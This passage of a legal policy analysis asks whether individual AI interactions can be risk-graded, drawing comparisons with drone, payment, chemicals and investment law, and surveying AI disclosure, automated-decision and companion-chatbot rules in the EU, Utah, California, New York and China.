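On Tuesday the firm flies the same drone across a town, beyond the pilot's sight, to inspect roofs. The flight exceeds the limits of the open category, so it falls into the specific category and the firm has to assess its risk. The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), from JARUS, a group of aviation authorities. The EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) added version 2.5 to its guidance through its *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025). According to the drone website EU Drone Port, member states may still accept applications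 under the older version for a transition period.

The firm first assesses the risk to people on the ground. JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) has a table that assigns a ground-risk class based on the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people per square kilometre. For a drone this small and slow, the class ranges from 1 over an area the operator controls to 7 over the most crowded places. Over a town with 3,000 people per square kilometre, it is 5.

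The firm can then reduce the class through safety measures. The calculator from CAA Norway, the Norwegian aviation authority, lets the firm deduct one point if most people below are under roofs the drone would not penetrate, and another for a parachute of medium reliability. With both deductions, the final ground-risk class is 3.

Next comes the chance of meeting another aircraft, from class a (extremely low) to class d (high). A low flight over a town in uncontrolled airspace starts in class c. The firm then looks up the required assurance level, from I to VI:

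| Final ground-risk class | Air risk a | Air risk b | Air risk c | Air risk d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or lower | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

Tuesday's flight needs level IV. The table applies the stricter of two requirements, one for the ground and one for the air, so the parachute makes no difference here. If the firm could show that other aircraft rarely fly so low over that town, the air risk would drop to class b, and the flight would need only level II with the parachute or level III without it.

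The assurance level determines how reliable the drone, the crew and the procedures must be, and how much proof the authority requires. The firm's own declaration is often enough at the lowest levels, while EASA must certify the drone's design at the highest. The firm must also show that the drone will not stray into a riskier area nearby, a requirement JARUS calls containment.

Two features of this scheme limit its relevance to AI. First, the authority does not grade every take-off. It authorises the firm for a described kind of flight, which the firm may repeat within the same limits. This is closer to grading a use of AI than a single interaction. Second, SORA covers very few hazards. According to EASA's *Specific operation risk assessment* (2023), it addresses fatal injuries to uninvolved people on the ground and in the air, but not damage to the environment or to industrial infrastructure.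 Two hazards can be compared on a single scale, but it would be much harder to place a mistranslation, an unfair ranking and bad medical advice on one.

The certified category depends partly on the product. A drone at least three metres across and designed to fly over crowds needs certification, as does any operation with a final ground-risk class above 7. Traficom's *SORA risk assessment*, guidance from the Finnish transport agency that seems to follow the older version, also excludes a flight from the specific category if the ground-risk table has no value for it. Drone law therefore treats a flight that cannot be graded as too risky for the ordinary procedure. Under the AI Act, by contrast, uses missing from Annex III stay outside the high-risk tier.

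### A 300-euro card payment

Payment law comes closer to grading single interactions. When someone pays online, the payment provider must normally apply strong customer authentication, a check of at least two independent things, such as a password and possession of a phone. Under Article 18 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the provider may skip this check for a low-risk payment.

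A payment qualifies only if its amount and the provider's fraud rate are low enough and a real-time analysis finds no warning signs. These include unusual spending, an abnormal location, malware and a known fraud pattern. The provider must combine several such factors into a risk score for each payment. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets these limits:

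| Payment of up to | Highest fraud rate for card payments | Highest fraud rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |

A card payment of 300 euros is above 250 euros, so the 500-euro row applies and the provider needs a fraud rate of 0.01% or less to skip the check. A provider with a rate of 0.008%, or 80 cents of fraud in every 10,000 euros, may skip it if nothing looks suspicious, but a provider with a rate of 0.05% may not. If the same customer spent 240 euros, both providers could skip it on the same condition.

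So the two providers may have to treat identical payments differently because of fraud in other people's payments. The regulation's chapter on *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* defines the fraud rate as the value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type. Providers calculate it over 90 days. In an answer to a question about the rules, the EBA, the EU's banking authority, confirmed that the rate covers both authenticated and exempted payments. In another answer, it said that only the provider applying the exemption must meet the limit, since the cardholder's bank cannot be expected to know the fraud rate of the merchant's bank.

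This gives providers a reason to grade payments honestly. A provider that skips the check too often will see more fraud, and if its fraud rate stays above the limit for two consecutive quarters, it loses the exemption for payments of that size. Even before then, it bears the losses from its mistakes, because under current law a payer who was not asked for strong authentication bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently.

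The regulation also covers small payments that add up. Under another of the *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a provider may skip the check for a remote payment of up to 30 euros unless the payer's earlier payments since the last check exceed either 100 euros in total or five in number, depending on which limit the provider applies. This stops a thief with a stolen card from making 29-euro purchases indefinitely. A similar counter for an AI assistant could catch an employer that ranked its applicants a few at a time, if the counter could identify rankings.

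### What the new payment rules change

The EU is about to replace the law behind this regulation. Berryman (2026), who works in payments, reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council adopted its position on the new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October, by 27 votes to none. *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) dates the Council's decision a week later. It also reports that a European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December. The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so not before autumn 2028. Until then, the answer for the 300-euro payment remains the same.

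The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) still exempts payments by risk but contains no table of thresholds. The EBA is to draft the conditions for a low-risk payment, and criteria for calculating fraud rates, within a year of the regulation's entry into force. The EBA may base exemptions on the level of fraud risk, the amount, how often the payment recurs, the payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer. The figures of 100, 250 and 500 euros may therefore change. Providers could still authenticate a payment even when an exemption applied.

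Monitoring becomes stricter, because the payer's provider would have to analyse each payment before carrying it out, and the recipient's provider before releasing the money. A provider that failed to do this would be liable if the payer lost money, and it would have to prove that it had done the analysis. The text lists the data providers may use, such as the amount, device and payment history. Banks already need most of these data to make the payment. An AI provider that graded every interaction would have to analyse what people wrote, which reveals far more than an amount and an account number.

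The new rules also address fraud that authentication cannot stop. If a caller pretends to be from a customer's bank and persuades the customer to pay, the customer will pass every check. The Portugal Brief explains that the bank would have to refund the full amount, provided the customer reported the fraud promptly to the bank and the police and had not been fraudulent or grossly negligent. A payment can therefore get the wrong grade without lasting harm to the payer, whereas a job applicant who lost an interview because of a bad ranking gets no comparable refund.

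### A solvent outside its assessed conditions

Chemicals law is the closest comparison to the AI Act's purpose-change rule, because it also deals with customers who use a product in ways its supplier did not assess. REACH, Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006, requires suppliers of many hazardous substances to describe the conditions for using them safely. This description, called an exposure scenario, may specify temperature, ventilation and protective equipment, and the customer receives it with the safety data sheet.

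Suppose a scenario covers cleaning metal with a solvent at room temperature, but a workshop heats the solvent in an open bath. More vapour escapes, so this use is outside the assessed conditions. Under Article 37, the workshop can ask the supplier to assess it. The supplier may refuse to protect health or the environment. The workshop can also change its process, find another supplier or assess the use itself.

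If the workshop does its own assessment, it can normally rely on the supplier's information about the solvent's hazards and study only the exposure that its own process causes. By contrast, an employer that changes an AI system's purpose takes on all of a provider's duties.

Article 37 also has several exemptions from the duty to write this assessment, called a chemical safety report. They include the following:

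- The business uses less than one tonne of the substance a year in total.
- The supplier did not have to prepare a chemical safety report itself, for example because it makes or imports less than ten tonnes a year.
- The substance makes up less than a specified share of a mixture.
- The business uses the substance for research and development on products or processes, and controls the risks adequately.

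A workshop that uses 700 kilograms of solvent a year is therefore exempt, while one that uses 1,300 kilograms is not. The exempt workshop must still consider the risks of its use, take suitable precautions and report the use to the European Chemicals Agency.

The AI Act's purpose-change rule has no such threshold, so one ranking might trigger all of a provider's duties or none. REACH suggests a better arrangement, with basic duties for any use outside the assessed conditions and a full assessment only above a fixed amount. A similar rule for AI could require an employer that ranked fewer than, say, 50 applicants a year to tell them about the ranking and have a person check the result, but not to prepare technical documentation.

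The figure of 50 would be somewhat arbitrary, as one tonne is, and a weaker measure of risk. Doubling the amount of solvent often increases exposure, and the people exposed usually work in the same building. Ranking 100 applicants instead of 50 affects twice as many people but makes each ranking no worse. A low number would limit the total harm but not how much each applicant could lose.

REACH also gives a business 12 months to meet the duties in Article 37 after it receives a safety data sheet with the substance's registration number. Article 25 of the AI Act gives an employer no comparable period. REACH can allow one partly because it regulates a continuing practice, whereas a year's delay would be useless for a duty that applied to a single AI answer.

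### When a sentence becomes investment advice

Investment law is the closest parallel to regulating single AI interactions, since its duties can depend on what somebody says. Under MiFID II, Directive 2014/65/EU, investment advice means giving a client a personal recommendation about one or more transactions in financial instruments. The adviser must present the recommendation as suitable for the client or base it on the client's circumstances. The recommendation must also concern a particular step, such as buying, selling or holding a particular instrument, and it does not count if it is made only to the public.

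Suppose a customer asks a bank's chat assistant about a fund. The assistant is giving information if it replies that the fund mostly holds European shares. But if it replies, "You retire in three years, so sell half of it and buy our bond fund," it is making a personal recommendation. Before making that recommendation, the bank must find out about the customer's investment knowledge, objectives, finances and ability to bear losses, and assess whether it is suitable.

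The law can therefore distinguish between two answers in one conversation, but a regulator may have to read the earlier messages to tell them apart. "The bond fund is less volatile" sounds like information, but it might amount to a recommendation if the customer has just described her age, savings and fear of losses and asked which fund to choose.

Even so, the duties fall on an investment firm, which needs authorisation to offer advice as a business. The firm can decide months in advance whether its assistant will give advice. If so, it can write the questions about the customer's finances, test the recommendations and arrange for someone to review them. Article 54 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565 expressly leaves responsibility for the suitability assessment with the firm when an automated system provides the advice.

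A general assistant could write the same recommendation for a private user. Its provider would usually not be authorised as an investment firm or have a procedure for assessing suitability. If a regulator decided that the provider was giving personal recommendations as a regular business, the provider would need a licence, and adding a warning to the answer would not be enough. Under investment law, the communication determines whether a regulated service is being provided, and the rules then apply to the firm that provides it.

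### Why these regimes work

Only payment law routinely grades each act separately and in real time. The other laws mostly regulate planned operations, continuing uses or firms that have prepared for a certain type of communication.

| Regime | What the law grades | What determines the grade | Who is responsible | Rules underneath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | A planned kind of flight | The drone's size and speed, people below, other aircraft | The operator | Product classes, registration and pilot training |
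| Payments | A single payment | Amount, fraud rate and warning signs | The payment provider | Authorisation and fraud reporting |
| Chemicals | A business's use of a substance | Conditions of use and yearly quantity | The business | The supplier's registration and hazard data |
| Investment advice | A communication with a client | Its content and the client's circumstances | The investment firm | Authorisation and rules on whom each product is for |

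Most of the facts in the third column are known before the operation or transaction takes place. The surveying firm knows its route before take-off, and a bank knows the amount before it sends the money. Investment advice is a partial exception because a conversation can turn unexpectedly towards a recommendation, but a firm can forbid its staff to continue until they have asked the necessary questions.

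An assistant also receives a request before answering it, but the request may not contain the fact that determines the tier, such as whether the person asking about a CV is a recruiter or the candidate. The provider could ask users to state their purpose, much as drone operators describe a flight. An aviation authority can look up how many people live in a town, but the provider would have few ways to check a user's answer.

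Conversations also have no equivalent of containment. The HR employee moved from a letter to a ranking to her chest pain in one chat window. A drone operator whose flight crossed a field, a town and an airport would need to plan for the riskiest part before take-off. The same approach would put a general assistant's whole session in the highest tier that any part of it might reach.

Payment law also has the advantage of a measurable fraud rate. Victims usually notice missing money and tell their bank, so the bank can measure how well its grading works and adjust it. Nobody can calculate a similar rate for unfair rankings, because applicants rarely see them and people disagree about what counts as unfair. A regulator could still measure something narrower, such as how often an assistant ranked applicants after its provider had excluded that use. This would show whether the provider kept to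 its limits, but not whether the rankings were good.

Responsibility is somewhat easier to assign. In drone law even a hobbyist is an operator with duties, so private use need not leave a gap. For the ranking, the employer is the obvious operator because it chose to use an assistant for hiring. For the chest-pain question, legislators would probably have to choose the provider, because the only other candidate is the employee who needs protection. Responsibility would then move from the employer to the provider in the middle of a session. The assistant's provider may also not know why someone is asking, whereas a payment provider can detect most fraud without knowing why a customer is buying something.

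The largest difference is probably in the underlying rules. When a bank grades a payment as risky, the extra check takes the customer only a few seconds because the bank set up its authentication system long before. Similarly, a surveying firm can apply for permission to make a riskier flight because somebody has already tested the drone and trained the pilot. The grade determines which existing safeguards the operator must use, or how much evidence it must produce before the operation starts.

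A provider could design an assistant to detect requests to rank job applicants and then show a warning, keep a record, send the result to a second person or refuse. These safeguards would not replace testing the assistant's rankings before employers use them, but a provider that has excluded ranking from the assistant's intended purpose has little reason to do that testing.

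## Which rules on AI already apply to a single interaction?

Several laws on AI already impose duties that depend on what happens in one exchange, and a Utah law defines a "high-risk artificial intelligence interaction". Most of these duties can be met during the exchange, for example by telling the user that they are talking to a machine. No law appears to require a conformity assessment for a single interaction, though some require testing before a tool or service is used.

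### Utah's definition

Utah enacted SB 226 in March 2025, and it took effect on 7 May. Under the enrolled (final) text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), an interaction with generative AI is high-risk if it involves any of the following:

- collecting sensitive personal information, including health, financial or biometric data
- giving personalised recommendations, advice or information that someone could reasonably rely on for significant personal decisions, including financial, legal, medical or mental health advice or services
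- any other application that the state's Division of Consumer Protection specifies by rule

Lawyers disagree about whether one of these elements is enough to meet the definition. Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025) joins the first two with "and", so an interaction would have to involve both sensitive data and significant advice. Gluck's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) gives the same reading. Knobbe Martens' *AI Compliance Chart for Businesses* joins them with "or", so either one would be enough.

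Knobbe Martens is almost certainly right. The enrolled text lists the three main elements with a single "or", just before the last one. Under the Utah Office of Legislative Research and General Counsel's *Utah Legislative Drafting Manual and Style Guide* (2025), drafters put the conjunction only between the last two items of a list, so this "or" joins all three. Context can override an "or", according to the manual, but here it supports it. If all three elements were required, no interaction would be high-risk until the Division made a rule covering it. The Utah Legislature's first version of the bill listed the four kinds of advice as a separate element, again with a single "or" before the last element.

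The difference would matter to a tenant who asks a lawyer's chatbot whether to break her lease. She could lose her home by following the advice, but if the chatbot never collected sensitive data, the conversation would not be high-risk under the cumulative reading.

### Who has to disclose, and when

The high-risk label triggers only one duty, which applies only to people who need a licence or state certification for an occupation regulated by Utah's Department of Commerce. They must prominently tell clients that they are interacting with generative AI when the interaction is high-risk and part of the service. They must do so aloud at the start of a spoken interaction and in writing before a written one. Other businesses that use generative AI in consumer transactions must disclose it only if the customer clearly and unambiguously asks, however risky the conversation is.

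Utah's duty to disclose AI up front covers medical advice only when a licensed professional provides the service. The provider of a general assistant therefore doesn't have to announce that the assistant is AI before it answers a question about chest pain. KSL's *Utah lawmakers bolster AI consumer protection laws* described the duty too broadly when it reported that any chatbot giving legal, financial or medical advice must identify itself up front.

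Two of Knobbe Martens' scenarios show how a professional's involvement can affect the duty to disclose. In one, a consumer uses a wearable device that analyses her health data, answers her questions and makes recommendations. Disclosure is probably not required, because no licensed professional is involved. In the other, a doctor prescribes the same device for a patient's care. Disclosure may be required, depending on whether the patient's use of the device at home counts as part of the doctor's services. The device could give both people identical answers, so the content of an interaction is not enough to determine the duty.

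Timing is also awkward, because professionals must disclose their use of AI at the start of a conversation that may become high-risk only later. They are therefore safer disclosing every time. In another of the firm's examples, a doctor on a video call discloses using AI only when the patient asks halfway through, which is too late.

The law's safe harbour encourages this. The Division cannot take enforcement action over the disclosure rules if the AI itself clearly discloses what it is at the outset and throughout the interaction. The enrolled text requires both, although Gluck's summary gives them as alternatives. A permanent "AI assistant" label would probably be enough, without anyone having to classify conversations. This works because labelling a harmless conversation costs almost nothing, whereas putting every conversation through a conformity assessment as a precaution would be expensive.

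The safe harbour may be broader than legislators intended. It covers the whole section on disclosure, which also requires professionals to follow the rules of their occupation when they work through AI. If the safe harbour is read literally, a label would protect a careless doctor from action by the Division under this law, but not from a malpractice claim, since the law leaves other remedies in place.

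The Division can impose a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, or ask a court for a fine, an injunction or repayment of money received. Breaking an order can cost up to $5,000 per violation. Davis Polk notes that consumers cannot sue under the law.

### Why Utah narrowed its earlier law

Utah's 2024 law, *Generative artificial intelligence* (Utah Legislature, 2024), required everyone in a regulated occupation to disclose AI use at the start of an interaction, regardless of risk. Sollitt (2025) reports in *Utah lawmaker looks to rollback ‘onerous’ AI regulation for these businesses* that the law's sponsor, Senator Kirk Cullimore, came to think this was "a little broad" and too "onerous" for businesses such as salons and barber shops. The 2025 law also covers only AI designed to simulate human conversation. According to Davis Polk, this excludes routine appointment reminders.

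Utah began grading interactions by risk to remove duties from low-risk exchanges, without adding any to high-risk ones. A barber's chatbot that suggests a haircut no longer has to disclose up front that it is AI, but a therapist's chatbot still does.

Utah's disclosure rules have barely changed since. They now form Chapter 77 of the state's commercial code, the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Amendments in 2026 changed cross-references but not the definition of a high-risk interaction. The July 2027 expiry date that Davis Polk gives for the amended legislation applies to Chapter 72, which contains the state's AI Policy Act, and not to the disclosure rules. If Chapter 72 expires, legislators will need to fix at least one definition that the disclosure rules take from it.

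There seems to have been no public enforcement of the disclosure duty for high-risk interactions by early December 2026. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over its My AI chatbot, but the Utah Department of Commerce's announcement (2025) presents the case as mainly about privacy and harm to children. It is therefore unclear how a court would apply the definition to a conversation that changes direction.

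### Disclosure under the AI Act

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has a similar aim but puts the duty on the provider. If an AI system is intended to interact directly with people, the provider must design it so that they are informed, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The duty attaches to the system, but each new person has to be informed. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

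The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count either one prompt and one reply or a conversation with many turns as an interaction. One prominent notice beforehand that the system is AI is usually enough, but a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions is not. The system must also say that it is AI whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused about it.

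The guidelines also grade interactions to a small degree. Periodic reminders are "likely to be necessary" in riskier contexts, including health advice, legal assistance, financial advice and conversations in which people may be in distress. A provider could comply by showing reminders all the time, but the European Commission warns that people learn to ignore constant banners, which is a modest reason to grade interactions even when the duty is easy to meet.

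A provider need not tell users that they are talking to AI if this is obvious. The European Commission gives the example of an internal assistant for trained staff in departments such as HR. If the employee in the example session uses such an assistant, its provider need not notify her, apparently even when she asks about her chest. The exemption depends on the assistant's intended and foreseeable audience, not on the topic, so the provider cannot rely on it if the general public can use the same assistant.

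Article 50(1) does not require disclosure to the five candidates in either case, because they never interact with the assistant. A duty to inform them would have to come from another rule, such as the one the AI Act places on employers that use high-risk systems.

Law enforcement has an exemption from disclosure that depends on the occasion. The law may authorise police to use an undercover chatbot without disclosing that it is AI, but disclosure is required if they use the same system for ordinary public enquiries. But the European Commission assesses the "particular deployment", which is closer to a use than to a single exchange.

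### When one request breaks a ban

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain practices, and most of its bans cover using a system as well as supplying it or putting it into service, so a single use can be enough to break the law. Suppose the HR employee uploaded a recorded job interview and asked the assistant whether the candidate's voice sounded nervous. That request could break the ban on inferring emotions at work, which the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices extend to recruitment. If she asked whether the candidate's cover letter sounded nervous, the ban would probably not apply, because the guidelines limit it to inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices.

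A single interaction can lead to the highest fine in the Act, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for most companies. But a ban is easy to attach to an interaction because compliance only requires someone not to act. An employer can refrain from asking about a candidate's nerves without having a quality-management system.

Some of the bans are harder to apply to one exchange. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only if they materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under the Act's recitals, this harm may build up over time. A companion chatbot could manipulate someone through hundreds of messages, none of which would break the ban alone.

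### Rights against a single automated decision

Data-protection law can protect people affected by an interaction even if they took no part in it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

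Rights under Article 22 of the GDPR apply to individual decisions rather than to the software that makes them. If a bank used the same program to sort its mail and to refuse a loan, only the refusal would give anyone these rights.

The Court of Justice interpreted the article in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a credit score for a loan applicant, and a bank then refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score worked, SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and gave only a general explanation. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

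The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency could call its score mere preparation and the bank making the formal decision would usually be unable to explain the score.

On this reasoning, the ranking of five job applicants could be a decision under Article 22. If the HR employee invites the top two and never opens the other three CVs, the assistant has effectively rejected three people. If she reads all five carefully and gives the ranking little weight, Article 22 probably does not apply. The prompt and the answer may be identical in both cases, so neither the assistant nor its provider could tell from the conversation which case it was.

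The judgment also relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. With only one ranking, it would be harder to prove that the employer had relied on it so heavily, particularly if the employee insisted that she had read the CVs. A right can therefore attach to one decision even when the best evidence for it comes from many decisions.

Human involvement therefore matters more under Article 22 than under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems. Article 22 does not apply when a person exercises genuine judgement over the decision, but merely approving every ranking would not be enough.

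### Companion chatbots

The laws that depend most directly on what users say are those on companion chatbots, which are designed to keep people company. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations and productivity, so it probably doesn't cover the HR employee's office assistant. A general assistant sold to consumers is a harder case, because some people use one as a friend even if the provider sells it for homework and spreadsheets.

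SB 243, as enacted in 2025, bars operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. At least every three hours of continuing conversation, the operator must also remind users it knows to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. New York's law on AI companions requires a similar three-hour reminder, for adults as well as minors, that the companion is not human.

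The California law has stronger remedies than Utah's disclosure rules. Someone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will give regulators a count of one kind of risky interaction, but a high count could mean either that many users were in distress or that the operator was good at noticing distress.

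Utah has a separate law for mental health chatbots, HB 452. According to Gluck, the chatbot must disclose that it is not human before a user first gets access, at the start of an interaction if the user has been away for more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. The supplier also may not use what the user has written to choose advertisements.

On 10 April 2026, five Chinese government bodies issued measures covering AI services that imitate human interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The measures took effect on 15 July. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that prompted them.

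The draft published in December 2025 would have gone further than California's law. Any user would get a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation and the provider would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The final measures may differ on these details. A human takeover could help someone in immediate danger, but it would also let a stranger read a very private conversation, perhaps because of a misunderstood joke.

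### Are these duties all light?

The table compares the main rules. The entries for China describe the December 2025 draft.

| Rule | Trigger | Duty | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah SB 226 | A high-risk interaction in a licensed professional's service | Disclose AI at the start | The professional |
| Utah SB 226 | A customer clearly asks about AI | Disclose AI | The business |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | A person interacts directly with AI and this is not obvious | Disclose AI, with reminders in riskier contexts | The provider |
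| AI Act, Article 5 | A banned use, such as inferring a candidate's emotions from their voice | Refrain | The provider or deployer, depending on the act |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects | Have a permitted ground and, usually, offer human review | The organisation responsible for the decision |
| California SB 243 | A user expresses suicidal thoughts | Refer the user to a crisis service | The operator |
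| California SB 243 | A known minor continues a conversation for three hours | Remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is AI | The operator |
| China's draft | Two hours of continuous use | Remind the user to pause | The provider |
| China's draft | An explicit threat of suicide or self-harm | Put a human in charge and contact someone close to the user | The provider |

Disclosures, reminders and referrals take little work, since software can produce them in a second. Human review takes more. One recruiter can reconsider five applications in an afternoon, but a bank that refuses thousands of loans a week needs trained staff to handle the appeals. Having a person take over a conversation is more demanding still, because someone must be available at all hours in case a user is suicidal.

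The duties are more alike in timing than in cost. Someone can perform each of them during the interaction or soon afterwards, if the preparations are in place. California makes the need for preparation explicit by requiring the protocol before a chatbot talks to anybody. The conversation triggers the referral, but the operator must already have a way to recognise the trigger, which may be difficult to build.

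Most of these laws also cover a conversation only if it involves a particular kind of product or role. Under SB 243, someone who mentions suicide to a companion chatbot is entitled to a referral, but someone who types the same words into a bot used only for customer service is not. Utah's definition looks more like a tier based on the interaction alone, but it has an effect only if the service involves a licensed professional.

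### Testing before the conversation

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, is probably the closest existing rule to a testing duty for single interactions. An employer may not use such a tool to screen a candidate unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The law applies only if the tool replaces or substantially assists human discretion, so a single ranking that the recruiter relied on heavily could be enough. If the HR employee worked in New York City, her request might be unlawful simply because nobody had audited the assistant for this purpose.

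So a law can make testing a condition of a single use. But the auditor examines the tool rather than the ranking of these five people, and must finish before the employee types her request. Similarly, under drone law, a particular flight may require a previously tested drone.

Under other laws, assessments cover more than a single interaction. The GDPR requires an impact assessment before an organisation starts certain high-risk types of data processing, and one assessment can cover a set of similar operations. China's draft would have required a security assessment when a provider launched a human-like service, changed it significantly, or reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Utah's HB 452 gives the supplier of a mental health chatbot a legal defence based on a policy that includes testing the chatbot as a whole before release and regularly afterwards.

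A failed Utah bill would have come closer to testing how a chatbot handles individual interactions. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), HB 438, would have required suppliers of companion chatbots to identify and mitigate "safety-critical situations", assess how well their protocols worked, and help independent evaluators examine them. The House passed the bill 68 to 1, but it did not pass the Senate, according to Ungovr's *Utah*, a tracker of AI laws.

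Under HB 438, evaluators would have examined whether the supplier's protocol detected dangerous situations and responded properly, rather than individual conversations, which cannot be tested before they happen. They could have tested the protocol on invented conversations before release, and later on records of real ones if privacy law allowed. A similar rule for an office assistant could require its provider to show how reliably it detects requests to rank applicants, but this would not establish whether the rankings were fair.

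## Does a single interaction have a risk that can be graded?

A single interaction has a risk only as an example of some type of interaction. Legislators can assign a risk tier to a type, such as asking an assistant to rank job applicants, and apply it each time someone makes such a request. This approach is coherent, and other laws already work this way, but it has two difficulties. The AI Act's heaviest duties must be met before any interaction takes place, and some serious harms appear only across many interactions.

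### Probability needs a class of cases

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For the HR employee's question about chest pain, severity is much easier to judge than probability. At worst, the assistant reassures her, she stays at her desk, and she dies of a heart attack.

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class chosen. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, notes that philosophers usually treat this as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. He argues that versions of the other main theories have it too, including those that define probability as a physical tendency or a degree of belief. On his view, a single case has a probability only relative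 to some class of cases.

Roth and Tolbert (2025) take an example from the philosopher Renée Bolinger in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*. A thousand people attended a rodeo and only ten paid. Ten of the thousand were former boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian former boy scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% if he counts as an attendee, 10% as a former scout and 33% as a Canadian. Using the narrowest class doesn't help, because Alfred was the only Canadian former scout there, so that class holds no information about anyone else.

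Doctors face the same problem when they assign a probability to an individual patient. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that calling the probability a degree of belief doesn't help, because a doctor still needs objective grounds for believing one figure rather than another.

### How dangerous is the chest-pain question?

Several teams have measured how often chest pain turns out to be serious. Most counted cases of acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and other sudden losses of blood supply to the heart.

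Reuter, Pradeau and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting acute coronary syndrome in males and females with chest pain*, followed up people who called three French emergency centres. Manten, Hummel and colleagues (2025), in *Sex differences in chest pain presentation, triage assessment, and outcomes*, studied patients who contacted an out-of-hours family doctor service in the Netherlands. The other two teams studied hospital emergency departments. Stewart, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Short‐Term Outcomes and Sex‐Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments*, covered 64,404 patients in Western Australia, and Legare, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *History, ECG, Risk Factors (HER) Scoring for Cardiac Risk Stratification*, covered 7,724 patients under 45 in one American health network.

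| People with chest pain | Outcome | Share affected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men calling French emergency centres | Acute coronary syndrome | 24% | Reuter and colleagues |
| Women calling French emergency centres | Acute coronary syndrome | 9% | Reuter and colleagues |
| Women contacting a Dutch out-of-hours service | Acute coronary syndrome | 5.4% | Manten and colleagues |
| Women at emergency departments in Western Australia | Acute coronary syndrome, or death within 30 days | 4.4% | Stewart and colleagues |
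| Patients under 45 at American emergency departments | A serious heart problem within 30 days | 1% | Legare and colleagues |

The outcomes differ slightly, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, if the employee is 40, her risk could be 9% or 1%, depending on whether she is classed as a woman with chest pain or as a person under 45. Neither class fits her well, because she hasn't called an emergency line or gone to hospital. The most relevant class would be people who ask a chat assistant about chest pain at work, but nobody seems to have measured their risk. They may have milder symptoms than people who call an ambulance, or they may underestimate severe ones.

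More detail about a case doesn't necessarily settle how risky it is. In the data that Reuter and colleagues used to build their prediction model for women, 75 of the 445 women aged 60 or over (17%) had acute coronary syndrome. Among women whose pain got worse when they changed position, 5 of 229 (2%) had it. A 62-year-old whose chest hurts more when she turns over belongs to both groups. Reuter and colleagues tried to combine age, medical history and the kind of pain into one prediction, but only their model for men still worked when tested on a second set of patients.

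These figures also describe the danger of the pain, while a tier for the interaction would have to reflect the danger of the answer. The answer causes harm only if the assistant wrongly reassures someone who is seriously ill and she acts on the reassurance. Suppose an assistant wrongly reassured 5% of seriously ill users and half of those users stayed at home as a result. With these invented numbers, the same exchange has about a 1 in 440 chance of causing harm if the employee belongs to the 9% class and a 1 in 4,000 chance if she belongs to the 1% class.

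### Types of interaction

To grade this one question, a regulator would first have to decide what kind of question it is. Every other question of that kind would then get the same grade, so a regulator can assign a risk tier to a single interaction only by grading the type it belongs to.

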